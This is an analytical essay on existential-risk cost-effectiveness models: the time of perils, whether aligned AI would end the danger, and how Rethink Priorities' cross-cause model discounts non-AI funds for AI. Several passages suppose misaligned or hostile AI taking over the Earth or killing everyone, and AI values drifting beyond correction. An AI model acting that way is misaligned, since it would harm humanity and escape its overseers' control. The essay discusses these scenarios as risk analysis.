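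A similar correction applies to a much more optimistic model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, in which people settle the stars at a tenth of the speed of light. In that model, spending on survival beats spending on global health if the extinction risk is below 1.34% per century. Thorstad assumes that settlers need a thousand years to fill each new world before moving on, which lowers the threshold to 0.145%.

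These corrections are sensible for a future that resembles the past, but much less convincing after an AI transition, which could change how people raise children or could produce digital minds that copy themselves. Thorstad acknowledges the possibility of digital minds, and notes that digital populations designed to expand would be far likelier than humans to fill the available space. Still, the projection of 30 billion births usefully suggests that the danger could end without a vast future following.

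### Muñoz Morán's twenty scenarios

Falling risk and growing value have a much larger effect together than either has alone. Muñoz Morán combined four patterns of risk with five patterns of value. Risk can stay constant, fall after one dangerous period, return for a second dangerous period, or decline exponentially towards a low floor. The value of a year can stay constant, grow linearly, quadratically or cubically, or grow quickly at first and then level off.

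In each of the 20 scenarios, an action removes 0.01% of the yearly risk for five years. The action is about 110 million times as valuable in a time of perils with cubic growth as in the baseline, where risk and value are constant. Adding a second dangerous period reduces the action's value by up to about a quarter, so a safer future can still make the action more valuable even if the present danger is not the last.

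The 110 million is roughly the product of two factors. If value is constant, the time of perils multiplies the baseline by about 18, because the later yearly risk of 0.01% gives humanity about 100 more centuries on average. If value instead grows with the cube of the number of centuries, an average year in that future is worth 6 × 100³, or six million, times as much as a year now. Multiplying 18 by six million gives 108 million. Under a constant yearly risk of 0.2229%, humanity lasts about 4.5 centuries on average, so cubic growth multiplies the baseline by only about 540.

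The size of the result therefore depends on guesses about the later risk and the rate of growth in the distant future. Muñoz Morán warned against relying on specific numbers from the model, because there is so little data to fit it to.

### How low the later risk would have to be

Critics objected to Muñoz Morán's default assumption that risk is 0.01% a year after the period of high risk ends. At that rate, a civilisation that survives the period has a chance of only about 4 in 10⁴⁴ of lasting another million years. Muñoz Morán accepted that a much lower figure might be more realistic, but had no strong intuition about it and thought that risk could also rise.

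One commenter on the CCM's launch post expected almost no extinction risk after about 2050. Another disagreed, replying that values such as 10⁷⁰ lives require a risk near 10⁻⁶⁰ per century. That figure is consistent with about ten billion lives per century, since 10⁷⁰ lives would then take 10⁶⁰ centuries.

The reply works well against anyone who moves from "almost no risk" to an astronomical number without doing the calculation. A risk of one in a million per century would count as almost none by most standards. At ten billion lives per century, it gives 10¹⁶ expected lives, 54 orders of magnitude short of 10⁷⁰.

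But 10⁶⁰ centuries is also far longer than the stars will shine, so anyone who expects 10⁷⁰ lives has to expect a gigantic population instead of such a long future. If each century had 10⁶⁰ lives, ten billion centuries would be enough, and risk would have to fall to around one in ten billion per century. That is still an extraordinary level of safety, but it is less absurd than 10⁻⁶⁰, and the question becomes whether such a population is possible.

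The expected value can also be large when we are unsure whether the risk will fall. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk stays at 20% per century forever, and a 10% chance that it drops to 0.01% per century after this one. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 0.1 centuries in the first case and 200 in the second, for an average of about 20. This is a tenth of what the action would be worth if we were certain of the time of perils, but still 200 times what it is worth under constant risk. The expected value is close to Thorstad's original result only if we are almost certain that lasting safety will never come.

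Survival is evidence about the level of risk. If the risk per century is constant but unknown, and every value from 0 to 100% is equally likely, the chance of extinction in the first century is one half. Low-risk civilisations are more likely to survive, so the chance for survivors falls to a third in the second century and a quarter in the third. The expected length of the future is then infinite. Nobody should take that starting assumption literally, but it shows how much a model can underestimate the expected length of the future by fixing a single constant risk in advance.

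A sceptic can reply that the chance of lasting safety is only one of several discounts to apply to the value of the future. The future might also be bad, or its population small, and multiplying by a tenth or a hundredth for each of a few such doubts would remove most of an astronomical value. The probability that the danger ends also includes cases where it ends only temporarily, with the risk falling for a few centuries and then returning with the next dangerous technology.

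### Wisdom, wealth and other planets

The astronomer Carl Sagan, who popularised the idea of a time of perils, thought humanity had become powerful faster than it had become wise. Ord hopes that humanity will mature, acquiring virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad finds this too vague to justify the drop in risk that pessimists need. For example, uniting the largest countries under one government would increase the number of people that government cared about by at most about 20-fold, while the risk would have to fall 200-fold, from 20% to 0.1% per century. Thorstad also doubts that voters would accept a government much more patient than they are.

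Leopold Aschenbrenner's growth model offers a mechanism. In this model, existential risk rises with consumption and falls with the output of a safety sector:

risk = *k* × *C*^*ε* ÷ *H*^*β*

where *C* is consumption, *H* is safety output, and *k*, *ε* and *β* are constants. As people get richer, additional consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they move workers and research into safety. Under some conditions the risk rises for a while and then falls exponentially towards zero. Economists have proposed the same pattern for pollution.

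Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but points out that pessimists mostly fear AI and engineered pandemics, which come from new technology rather than consumption. Safety technology can also be dangerous. A system that deflects asteroids from Earth could also steer them towards it, and Ord, among others, thinks developing one would be a bad idea. Aschenbrenner's result also assumes that society allocates its resources optimally, but each country has an incentive to leave protecting the world to others.

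Settling other planets would protect against risks that strike each planet independently, such as asteroids and volcanoes. If five planets each faced an independent 1% risk in a century, the chance of losing all of them in that century would be one in ten billion. But Ord puts the natural risk over the next hundred years at one in 10,000 and the total risk at one in six, so removing the natural risk would barely change the total. Thorstad notes that a few colonists on Mars would hardly stop an AI that had taken over the Earth. Colonies many light-years apart would have more warning, but they are millennia away.

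In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an early version of this work, Thorstad (2022) concluded that the hypothesis is probably false. In the later version, Thorstad says only that these three arguments are inconclusive. The more cautious wording is better, since the hypothesis could be true even if all three arguments for it fail. Thorstad also leaves out the argument that matters most to people with short AI timelines.

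### Would aligned AI end the danger?

That argument holds that AI is both the largest present danger and the way out of the others. David Bernard of Rethink Priorities examined it in *Charting the precipice* and divided the case for the overwhelming value of existential risk work into 18 premises. For the danger to end, the following have to be true:

1. Humanity survives until somebody builds an aligned AI.
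2. That AI can remove nearly all of the existential risk from other sources.
3. It also prevents misaligned AI from causing a catastrophe later.
4. It stays aligned indefinitely.
5. Nobody who controls it uses it to cause a catastrophe.
6. No unforeseen danger arises that it cannot handle.

Short timelines make humanity more likely to survive until the transition. In the three-programme example, pandemics and nuclear war together destroy humanity before year 20 in only 1.4% of cases. The transition itself poses a larger risk, but AI safety work is meant to reduce that risk.

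It is harder to assess whether AI could remove the other risks. Bernard doubts that even a very capable AI could stop supervolcanoes or gamma-ray bursts, but this hardly matters, because a natural risk of 0.01% per century already falls in the most favourable row of Thorstad's table. Engineered pandemics matter much more, and to remove that risk, either defences have to keep pace with new pathogens or the AI has to stop anyone from making them, which might require more surveillance than people would tolerate. Thorstad's asteroid example applies here too, since an AI that speeds up all research also speeds up the invention of weapons.

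On a single planet, an aligned AI with a head start and control of most computing power might be able to hold off misaligned ones. JordanStone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that this would fail across a galaxy. Destruction has always been easier than defence, and a hostile superintelligence that doesn't care about its own survival could use weapons that nothing can defend against. The aligned AI would have to watch every inhabited system and prevent any rival from appearing, even though signals take years to travel between neighbouring stars.

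The premises about lasting alignment and about misuse are hard to satisfy together. If people keep control of the AI, its safety depends on their institutions, and all of Thorstad's doubts about wisdom and patience apply again. If they give up control, a small drift in its values could become permanent because nobody could correct it. An AI that helps people improve their institutions might avoid this dilemma, but anyone who claims this would have to show how.

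Unforeseen dangers could keep risk high. Thorstad observes that pessimists attribute today's high risk to new technology, and the future will have much more of it. JordanStone guesses that more than half of the dangers to a galactic civilisation are still unknown. One possible reply is that the number of dangerous inventions is finite, so a civilisation that has survived all of them is safe, but no one knows whether that is true or how many are left.

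Settling space could make a safe period dangerous again. JordanStone lists several catastrophes that might spread through a whole galaxy. Self-replicating machines could hunt down every settlement. Hypothetical strange matter might convert ordinary matter into more strange matter on contact. In vacuum decay, also hypothetical, a bubble of altered physics would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. More settlements mean more people able to start such a catastrophe, and only one would have to succeed, so JordanStone concludes that a catastrophe of this kind is practically certain to happen eventually.

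If each settled system had a one in a trillion chance per century of starting a galactic catastrophe, 100 million settled systems would have a combined risk of 0.01% per century. The civilisation would then have almost no chance of lasting 100 million years, but it would last a million years on average, with an enormous population. On these numbers, JordanStone's argument limits the value of survival but doesn't make it small. The catastrophe is also not inevitable if the risk keeps falling. If the 0.01% risk per century halved every million years, there would be about a 14% chance that the catastrophe never happened.

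To prevent these catastrophes, JordanStone wants a system of government that spreads with or ahead of the settlers, cannot be overthrown or evaded, knows every route to disaster, and can observe and stop anyone who pursues one. It should also be able to absorb or cooperate with any alien civilisations it meets. JordanStone admits that this sounds authoritarian and close to describing a god, and proposes banning interstellar travel until someone solves the problem. Such a government would make lasting safety depend on the same aligned superintelligence as the original argument, but the superintelligence would have a far harder task.

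Bernard thinks it reasonable to assign a low probability to the full case for overwhelming value, and suggests that anyone who relies on that case alone must be comfortable acting on a chance of less than 1%. As an illustration, if all 18 premises were necessary and independent, and each had a 50% chance of being true, the conclusion would have a 0.00038% chance of being true. If each premise had a 75% chance, the figure would be 0.56%.

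These figures are a poor guide to whether the danger will end. Some of the 18 premises are about animals, aliens, digital minds and moral theory, which affect how good a safe future would be but not whether we get one. The premises are also correlated. For example, an AI able to prevent engineered pandemics would probably also be good at containing rival AIs. Bernard partly acknowledges this problem by warning that multiplying probabilities in this way can mislead. One of the premises, that advanced planning systems will be feasible to build, also looks much more likely now than it did in 2023.

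Only the last five premises in the list above concern what happens once an aligned AI exists. If they were independent and each had a 50% probability, the chance of lasting safety would be 3%. At 75% each it would be 24%, and at 90% each it would be 59%. Suppose again that the risk this century is 20% and then either stays there or drops to 0.01%. With those three chances of lasting safety, removing a tenth of this century's risk would be worth about 6, 48 and 118 centuries, compared with 0.1 if the risk were certain to stay at 20%.

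## Discounting other work for what AI may do

An aligned AI that ended the danger from pandemics would make most biosecurity work unnecessary from then on, and a misaligned AI that killed everyone would cut short the benefits of almost every charity. Both possibilities are reasons to value other work less today. Rethink Priorities at first represented both with a single percentage in its 2026 cross-cause model, but later replaced it with several inputs.

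### Funds, grids and worldviews

The model divides a budget, $200 million by default, among eight charitable funds. Longview Philanthropy's Frontier AI Fund pays for AI safety, Sentinel Bio for biosecurity, and Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund for nuclear safety. The other five work on global health, lead poisoning and farmed animals. (Rethink Priorities has received grants from Longview and from two of the animal funders. It says that it assesses all the funds independently.)

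For each fund, the team simulates the possible effects and sorts them into a grid of six time periods by eight attitudes to risk. The model then converts the grid into a single score using a "worldview", which consists of moral weights, a weight for each time period, an attitude to risk and, in the May version, a discount for AI. At launch there were 14 worldviews, each with a probability. The model combines their scores by several methods, such as simulated bargaining, and allocates the money in steps of $2 million, lowering a fund's score as it receives more.

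Duffy explained that the estimates for catastrophic risks largely assume a time of perils, so most of the value of preventing extinction lies more than 500 years away. Under five of the 14 worldviews, which have a combined probability of 30%, nothing after the first 100 years counts.

Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* gives scores based on data from 31 March 2026. They are for a worldview that counts only humans and gives effects beyond year 500 a weight of 0.1, with the AI discount set to zero. The "upside-sceptical" scores sharply reduce the weight of the best 2.5% of outcomes.

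| Fund | Risk-neutral score | Upside-sceptical score |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio (biosecurity) | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| Longview (nuclear) | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ |
| Longview (AI) | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell (global health) | 20,024 | 19,796 |

Biosecurity leads AI by 10 to 1 in the risk-neutral column, whereas AI leads by 11 to 1 in the three-programme example. On the homepage of its *Cross-Cause Fund*, Rethink Priorities says it is less confident in the split among these three funds than in the rest of the allocation, because the split depends on how much extinction risk comes from each source.

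The AI fund's positive score is a small difference between very large possible gains and losses. Discounting the best few per cent of outcomes lowers the score by about 2.8 × 10³¹, or 26 times its value. If the remaining outcomes were 10% less bad on balance, the fund's risk-neutral score would roughly triple.

### One discount for everything except AI

Under the May rule, a worldview that gives an X% chance to a near-term AI catastrophe takes X% off the score of every fund that does not work on AI:

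discounted score = (1 − X) × original score

If X is 40%, the biosecurity fund's score falls from 1.12 × 10³¹ to 0.67 × 10³¹, and the AI fund's score does not change.

The default was in fact 40%. Marcus Davis, who runs Rethink Priorities, called it an approximation without a rigorous model behind it. Davis had informally asked several people who work on AI or on comparing causes, including some at AI companies, and then used personal judgement. Davis hoped to replace the figure with the results of a formal survey or a Delphi panel, in which experts revise their estimates after seeing one another's.

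A commenter doubted that 46% of the money should go to ordinary animal welfare projects when AI was advancing so fast, and asked whether the discount covered only extinction or also a world so changed that today's charities no longer matter. Davis answered that the 40% discount was meant to be large enough for both. Raising it to 90% would hardly change the share for animals, would not send much more to AI, and would reduce the total for catastrophic risks. Davis said this was because of how risk attitudes, diminishing returns and the combination of worldviews interact.

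The March scores make the result less surprising. The discount shrinks all the non-AI funds' scores in proportion, so it never changes their order and can only help the AI fund. With these scores, biosecurity is the best first grant under a risk-neutral worldview until the discount passes 90.2%. Under an upside-sceptical worldview, the AI fund has a large expected harm, which discounting the other funds doesn't change, while GiveWell still scores about 2,000 after a 90% discount.

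The drop in the catastrophic-risk total is harder to explain. Davis thought the discount on biosecurity and nuclear work was the likely cause, but work on hens gets the same discount. Within any one worldview, the money that biosecurity loses can therefore only go to AI, so the total for catastrophic risks cannot fall. The drop must come from how the model combines conflicting worldviews.

A percentage cut also makes a fund with a negative score look less harmful. Taking 40% off −5.18 × 10²⁹, for example, gives −3.11 × 10²⁹.

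### The slider in Donor Compass

People who took the Donor Compass quiz set the discount themselves. They answered the question "How much priority should reducing existential risk from AI receive over other causes?" on a slider from 0% (no adjustment) to 100% (only AI work has any value).

One user told Rethink Priorities that this slider baffled both them and a colleague who took the quiz at the same time. Someone answering quickly might take 0% to mean that AI risk doesn't matter. On a closer reading, the slider gives AI work extra priority, but the user didn't see why anyone should need to add that by hand when the model should already include it. The user also had no idea what 20% or 50% would mean.

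The complaint is justified. The question is about priority, the explanation below it is about benefits being cut short, and the slider sets a discount. Under the rule in the launch post, someone who thinks there is a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe should enter 20%. Someone who wants half of the money to go to AI safety might enter 50%, but that wouldn't produce the split they want. With the March scores and a risk-neutral, human-focused worldview, the first $10 million goes to biosecurity at every setting up to 90%, and to AI at 91%.

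Davis's answers to someone else about the 40% default provide some of the missing explanation. Another critic wanted more options for the moral weight of animals, and Davis replied that the quiz was deliberately simplified and that people with detailed views should use the advanced mode. The baffled user had already tried that mode and described it as a raw spreadsheet full of unexplained technical terms.

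### Extinction, obsolescence and lost time

A discount for AI might represent the chance that humanity does not survive, the chance that AI makes the work pointless, or a shorter time in which to do the work, and each of these requires a different number.

If the discount is for extinction, and there is a 40% chance that everyone dies at the AI transition, then how much expected value a programme loses depends on when its benefits arrive.

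| Benefit | Value lost if the transition comes in year 20 | Value lost if it comes in year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight years of better conditions for hens | 0% | 15% |
| Saving a child who would live another 60 years | 27% | 37% |
| Preventing extinction before the transition | about 40% | about 40% |

The blanket 40% discount is about right for work whose value lies in the distant future, but far too high for work to help hens, unless the AI transition is very close.

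In the three-programme example, the biosecurity programme loses half its value if AI ends its usefulness in year 10 instead of year 20. That could happen because AI-designed vaccines have ended the danger, or because AI-designed pathogens get past the programme's detectors. The loss is 50% either way, but a funder can stop paying for biosecurity in the first case, while new biosecurity work becomes more urgent in the second. This difference matters when a model scores funds rather than projects, because a fund can change what it pays for. Davis made this point about the animal funds, which know about AI and will probably adapt. The commenter replied that organisations tend to change slowly, and guessed that people in biosecurity would find it easier to redeploy than people in animal welfare.

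An earlier AI transition can reduce the gain from other work far more than a modest chance of extinction does. A 10% discount lowers the biosecurity programme's gain from 0.0089 to 0.0080 percentage points and raises AI's lead from 11:1 to 12:1. Moving the transition from year 20 to year 5 cuts the gain by three quarters and raises the lead to 44:1. Even the default discount of 40% reduces the gain only as much as moving the transition from year 20 to year 12.

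The probability of catastrophe does not measure this loss. Under the May rule, someone certain that the transition will come in five years and go well should enter 0%, even though the biosecurity programme would then have only five years of pandemic risk to work on. The discount also doesn't include a date, so a user whose timelines shorten has to work out a new percentage by hand.

A shorter time also affects when to give. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* considers it plausible that AI will become transformative within the coming decade, and advises donors concerned about AI safety to give more now. It also suggests that risk-neutral donors consider saving a good part of their money, because AI might bring large investment returns and new things to fund. Saving makes sense for a cause that will still need money after the transition, but much less sense for biosecurity in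 the three-programme example, where every year of waiting uses up part of the effective window and nothing is left to fund afterwards.

### Multipliers, wash-out and cluelessness

By 19 August 2026, Rethink Priorities had replaced the single discount with a multiplier for each fund. The multiplier is a best guess at how developments in AI will change the fund's expected cost-effectiveness, excluding extinction, which the model handles separately. It can raise or lower the estimate.

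| Version | Treatment of AI | Treatment of time |
|---|---|---|
| Data of 31 March 2026 | One discount on all non-AI funds, set to zero in the published examples | One weight for each of six periods |
| Launch on 20 May 2026 | One discount, 40% by default | One weight for each of six periods |
| By 19 August 2026 | A multiplier for each fund, with extinction separate | A wash-out factor and a cluelessness factor for each of six periods |

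The fund made its first grants, totaling more than $700,000, between the launch and August. Webster's description of them in *Cross-Cause Fund* still referred to the discount. The allocation in force at launch dated from 18 May. If animal welfare received 46%, and 2.5 times as much as global health, as another commenter wrote in August, then global health received about 18%, and AI, biosecurity and nuclear work together received about 36%. The team publishes its default inputs in linked tables and records changes to the model in a public log.

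The multipliers improve on the old discount because they allow AI to affect work on biosecurity and hens differently, and because they also apply to the AI fund, which the old discount exempted. For the Cross-Cause Fund's allocation, Rethink Priorities treats AI's effect on each fund as a fixed input that is the same for every worldview. The same compromise input is therefore used for a worldview in which the transition comes in 2028 and one in which it comes in 2045.

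To apply that compromise to the three-programme example, suppose again that the transition has an 80% chance of coming in 2028 and a 20% chance of coming in 2045. Counting from the end of 2026, the expected time before the transition is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 19, or 5.4 years. The biosecurity programme's estimate was based on 20 years, so its multiplier is 5.4/20, or 0.27. Using only the likelier date would give a multiplier of 0.1.

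A multiplier of 0.5 can mean that a programme will certainly do half as much good, or that it is equally likely to do all of the good or none of it. Davis wanted a later version to show this difference, which a single number per fund still cannot do. If the multiplier scales every simulated outcome, then under risk-averse worldviews the model will overvalue work that AI might make pointless.

The time factors also changed. "Wash-out" is the possibility that a fund's effects fade, or that the future turns out smaller than the model assumes. "Cluelessness" is the possibility that there is no good reason to think the effects in a given period are good rather than bad, in which case a worldview can exclude them. Both factors have a value between 0 and 1 for each worldview and period. An AI transition could be a reason to lower either factor, because it might wipe out the effects of a law passed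 today or make it impossible to tell whether the law will help.

In May, the model used one weight per period for both purposes. The same weight also had to represent the moral view that only people alive today matter, which Duffy named as a weakness of the model. Now a worldview can represent that position by giving little weight to the life-years of people born later.

These factors have little influence on the ranking of catastrophic-risk work. A worldview applies the same factors to all the funds, so if nearly all of the value of the AI, biosecurity and nuclear funds lies beyond year 500, a factor of 0.1 for that period divides all three scores by about ten and leaves their order unchanged. It hardly affects the comparison with global health either. With the March scores, the weight on the last period would have to fall to about 2 × 10⁻²⁸ before a risk-neutral worldview preferred GiveWell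 to biosecurity. A commenter asked whether the model was very sensitive to the difference between a weight of zero and any other number for that period, and Duffy confirmed that it can be. Duffy added that the mix of worldviews reduces the effect, and that a very risk-averse worldview might avoid some catastrophic-risk funds because they could make extinction more likely.

The periods also represent extinction poorly. In the March figures, 90% of the lives that GiveWell's fund saves are in the first five years, so the model appears to date a benefit by when someone is saved, not by when they live the extra years. If a user lowers the factors for every period from year 20 onwards to 0.6, to represent a 40% chance of extinction in year 20, this removes only 0.2% of the value of the lives saved. For a child with 60 years left to live, it should remove 27%.

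### Counting the same loss twice

The biosecurity programme's gain of 0.0089 percentage points in the three-programme example already accounts for the chance that people saved from a pandemic die in the AI transition. Without that risk, the gain would be 0.0099 points. A modeller who subtracts another 10% "for AI risk" counts the risk twice and gets 0.0080.

Something like this probably happened in the May version. Duffy said that the value of the future in the catastrophic-risk estimates depends on the chance that humanity survives to enjoy it, and the model divides total extinction risk among AI, biological and nuclear causes. The estimates for the biosecurity fund therefore seem to have already allowed for extinction by AI. The 40% discount, which was meant to cover extinction as well as obsolescence, would then have counted that risk a second time. If the AI extinction risk in the estimates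 was 10%, a total reduction of 40% would have required a further discount of only 33%, because 0.9 × 0.67 is about 0.6. The error would have made little practical difference to the fund's grants, because even a 90% discount changed little.

Separating extinction from the multipliers removes this overlap if users keep to the definitions. But the definition of wash-out includes the possibility of a smaller future, and a user might reasonably take that to include extinction from AI. They would then lower the wash-out factors for a danger that the model has already counted. This would have little effect on the comparison between biosecurity and AI, since both funds get the same factors, but it would make both look worse relative to work on hens or malaria.

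A bigger mistake is possible with dates. Take someone who now expects the transition in year 5 of the three-programme example:

1. The user shortens the risk era from 20 years to five, which correctly raises AI's lead to 44 to 1.
2. The user also enters a multiplier of 0.25 for biosecurity, because AI will arrive so soon. AI's lead becomes 178 to 1.
3. Finally, the user takes off 10% for the chance that the transition kills everyone. AI's lead is now 197 to 1, more than four times what it should be.

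Each step sounds sensible on its own. A user can just as easily make the opposite mistake, by assuming that the model already accounts for timelines and leaving the multiplier at 1 when the fund's estimate assumes 20 years of pandemic risk. The result is then 11 to 1. A multiplier is clear only if readers know the date and the risks that the original estimate assumed, so a table of default multipliers should state both.

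### What should lower or raise a multiplier

In 2025, researchers at Rethink Priorities considered whether short timelines make work outside AI useless, and concluded that the answer depends on the project. Their reasons are a good guide to setting multipliers.

How much to discount a project depends mostly on how soon it produces its benefits. An insecticide-treated bed net lasts about three years, so even an AI transition in year 5 would reduce its benefits little, except for the years of life that the people it saves may lose. A campaign meant to change the law in 15 years could lose much more of its value.

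A project's multiplier should also depend on what stands in the way of success. AI is likely to be best at inventing things, such as a malaria drug, but many projects also face political, cultural or economic obstacles. Cheap cultured meat would not end factory farming if people refused to eat it. Meat companies will also have AI to help defend their business, whereas no industry will use it to defend malaria. On these grounds, drug research should have a lower multiplier than campaigns against factory farming, since AI is more likely to do the researchers' job for them.

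Some work becomes more valuable, and the researchers give the example of making it harder to buy the ingredients for biological weapons. At present this helps only a little, because most people who might want such a weapon don't know how to make one. If AI supplies the knowledge, the ingredients become the main obstacle. Suppose 1,000 people want to carry out an attack, ten of them know how, and controls on ingredients would stop one in ten of those who know how. The controls prevent one attack. If AI helps 200 of the 1,000 learn how, the same controls prevent 20.

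Davis suggested something similar about protective equipment. AI could cause a catastrophe through a pandemic, so masks also reduce the risk from AI, and Davis could imagine separate discounts for biosecurity and nuclear work for this kind of reason. In the three-programme example, if a fifth of the 10% transition risk works through engineered pathogens and the biosecurity programme also removes 1% of that fifth, the programme's gain rises from 0.0089 to 0.0286 percentage points, a multiplier of 3.2. The AI programme's lead over it then shrinks to about 3.4 to 1.

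The loss of time works against these effects. If the transition moves from year 20 to year 5, AI would have to quadruple the yearly pandemic risk before then just to restore the biosecurity programme's original value.

A sceptical commenter on the researchers' argument thought multipliers well above 1 would be rare, because work that looked great before one considered AI will not usually look much better afterwards. That seems a sensible starting point for most charities, which nobody chose with AI in mind. Biosecurity is a likely exception, because AI directly increases the danger it addresses.

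Another commenter argued that the researchers had picked too easy a target. AI will make hardly any project worthless, the commenter said, but many might lose 50–90% of their expected value, enough to justify moving a lot of money. The researchers agreed that AI could greatly reduce the value of many projects, but said it could also raise the stakes of others. In the three-programme example, applying a 50–90% loss (a multiplier of 0.5 to 0.1) to biosecurity would put AI's lead over it between 22 to 1 and 111 to 1. However, the commenter did not derive the range, and a loss of that size would not always change the ranking. A project five times as good as the next best option would still be ahead after losing 70% of its value.

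The researchers also pointed out that an upheaval large enough to undermine other work should undermine much of today's AI work too. Suppose again that both programmes have a 10% chance of becoming obsolete each year. For a transition in year 20, the multiplier is 0.12 for the AI programme and 0.40 for the biosecurity programme. A user who applied only the biosecurity multiplier would put AI's lead at 28 to 1 instead of 3.4 to 1.

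## Which inputs decide the ranking of AI, biosecurity and nuclear work

A donor can use an existential risk model to estimate whether AI safety does more good than malaria nets, or more good than biosecurity. The inputs that matter most for the comparison with nets have almost no effect on the comparison with biosecurity.

### Why the value of the future cancels

Rethink Priorities found when building the CCM that the value of existential risk work over a long future depends mainly on how long humanity lasts and how fast it spreads through space. Other factors, such as how good each future life is, made little difference.

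Suppose that each programme in the three-programme example costs $1 billion and that the population stays at eight billion. For comparison, Duffy estimated for Rethink Priorities (2023) that malaria nets avert about 19 DALYs per $1,000.

| Cutoff | AI (DALYs per $1,000) | Biosecurity | Nuclear | Malaria nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 630 | 65 | 26 | 19 |
| 1,000 years | 7,700 | 700 | 280 | 19 |
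| 1 million years | 7.9 million | 710,000 | 280,000 | 19 |

When the cutoff moves from 100 years to a million years, AI work goes from being 33 times as cost-effective as bed nets to about 400,000 times. Compared with biosecurity work, it only goes from 9.7 times as cost-effective to 11 times.

The reason is that the same future follows whichever programme saves humanity. Suppose a programme costs *C* and, if it works, removes a share *f* of a danger that carries a total extinction risk *R* during the programme's effective window. Its value per dollar is then roughly

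*V* × *S* × *f* × *R* × *k* ÷ *C*

where *V* is the value of the future, *S* is humanity's overall chance of survival, and *k* allows for failure and backfire:

*k* = chance of any effect × (chance that it is good − chance that it is bad × relative size of the harm)

*V* and *S* cancel when we divide one programme's value by another's. The ratio then depends on the size of each risk (*R*), the share of it that a dollar removes, the effective window, and the chances of success and backfire. In the three-programme example, only *R* differs. For a risk as large as AI's 10%, *R* ÷ (1 − *R*) is more accurate than *R*, so AI's lead is 0.111 ÷ 0.01, or 11 to 1.

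The 2026 cross-cause model shows the same split. In one worked example from Rethink Priorities, a donor with $10 million puts 80% weight on an upside-sceptical worldview and 20% on a risk-neutral one. If the donor divides the money between the worldviews by weight, GiveWell gets $8 million and biosecurity gets $2 million. If the model averages the scores first, biosecurity gets everything, because a fifth of a score around 10³¹ is still far larger than GiveWell's 20,000. The enormous value of the future determines how much GiveWell loses, but it doesn't explain why the rest goes to biosecurity rather than to AI or nuclear work.

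One commenter on the CCM's launch post argued that the value of the future should partly cancel out even when comparing existential risk work with global health. If economic growth affects the extinction risk from AI, then malaria nets also change that risk slightly, and the value of the future multiplies their effect too. The commenter was 90% confident that a fund for long-term causes beats GiveWell's charities by less than 10¹⁰ to 1, far below the ratios of 10⁷⁰ that some calculations imply. Another commenter replied that saving lives mostly speeds history up slightly, which hardly changes the risk. Nobody in the exchange knew whether nets raise or lower extinction risk, so the argument is a good reason to distrust a ratio of 10⁷⁰ but not to prefer nets.

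### When it does not cancel

Smaller catastrophes break the cancellation, because the benefit of preventing one does not grow with the length of the future. Suppose there is also a 0.5% chance each year of a nuclear war that kills a billion people, who would each have lived another 40 years, and that the nuclear programme removes 1% of this risk too. That adds about 37 DALYs per $1,000 at any of the cutoffs in the table. With a cutoff of a million years, nobody would notice. With a cutoff of 1,000 years, AI's lead over nuclear work falls from 27 to 1 to 24 to 1. With a cutoff of 100 years, it falls from 24 to 1 to 10 to 1, and nuclear work almost catches up with biosecurity. (Counting smaller pandemics would move biosecurity ahead again.)

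A near cutoff also favours programmes that prevent deaths in the early years. If the AI transition comes in year 50 and the model stops counting in year 150, preventing extinction at the transition gains at most 100 years, while preventing a pandemic in year 10 can gain 140. AI's lead over biosecurity is then about 3.5 to 1, compared with 4.4 to 1 when the model counts a very long future.

The cancellation can also fail over a long future if one programme changes what the future is like. Clatterbuck suggests that how humanity persists may matter more for cost-effectiveness than whether it persists, because the value of the future varies by a factor of millions between scenarios. If the AI programme also made the future 0.1% better for those who survive, for example by making a permanent dictatorship a little less likely, that improvement would be worth nearly as much as the programme's whole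 effect on survival. AI's lead over biosecurity would rise from 11:1 to 21:1. The CCM leaves out such effects. If most of the danger from AI lies in who ends up in control, this omission probably distorts the ranking more than any choice of cutoff.

### The CCM's default projects

Under the CCM's default settings, a natural-disaster project ranks about as high as two AI projects, whereas 80,000 Hours puts technical AI safety research first in its career advice. Asked about this difference, a CCM team member said that 80,000 Hours probably considers effects more than 1,000 years ahead, and that smaller disasters matter less over that period.

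The reply is right about the direction of the effect, but smaller disasters can hardly account for a tie. Ord estimates the risk over the next century at 10% for AI and about 0.01% for supervolcanoes, the largest natural risk apart from pandemics. If both projects remove the same share of their risk per dollar, the AI project is about 1,000 times as cost-effective when only extinction counts. Disasters that each kill 100 million people would have to strike about twice a year for 1,000 years to make up the difference. The defaults must therefore also assume a smaller risk from AI, a much cheaper way to reduce natural risk, or much worse odds of success for the AI projects.

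The larger AI project's disputed 3% chance of success looks less pessimistic when the project's effect is measured in basis points of risk removed per billion dollars. Using the other inputs as well, a commenter calculated that spending $8 billion to $20 billion on the project would reduce existential risk by about 0.6% over the next century. If that means 0.6 percentage points, the project removes 3 to 7.5 basis points per billion dollars. If it means 0.6% of a total risk of one in six, the project removes 0.5 to 1.25. Both results fall within the range of 0.1 to 10 that researchers typically give for projects that work, even though they already include the chance of failure. The team considered raising the chance that the project has some effect and lowering the chance that the effect is good. This could leave the expected reduction unchanged while making the project look much worse to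 a cautious donor.

The commenter who thought the 3% was too low also objected that the smaller AI project reduces risk by a factor of only 0.000001 to 0.000055, which "seem like many zeroes". Whether that factor is too small depends on the project's cost. If the factor is an absolute reduction and the project costs $10 million, it removes 1 to 55 basis points of risk per billion dollars, which ranges from ordinary to wildly optimistic.

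### Duffy's twelve scenarios

Duffy's study tests how cost-effective existential risk work is without counting the far future. It values only people alive in the next 120 to 180 years, assumes that population and quality of life stay close to current levels, and gives no weight to animals. Duffy, then in their early twenties, based the 120-to-180-year range on estimates of when their grandchildren and great-great-grandchildren would die. Each of twelve scenarios describes a $100 million project by its chance of having any effect, the chance that the effect is good, the size of a bad effect relative to a good one, and the basis points of risk it would remove per billion dollars if all goes well.

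| Scenario | Chance of any effect | Chance that an effect is good | Basis points per $1 billion if good | Expected basis points per $1 billion | DALYs averted per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 55% | 0.5–5 | 0.2 | 13 |
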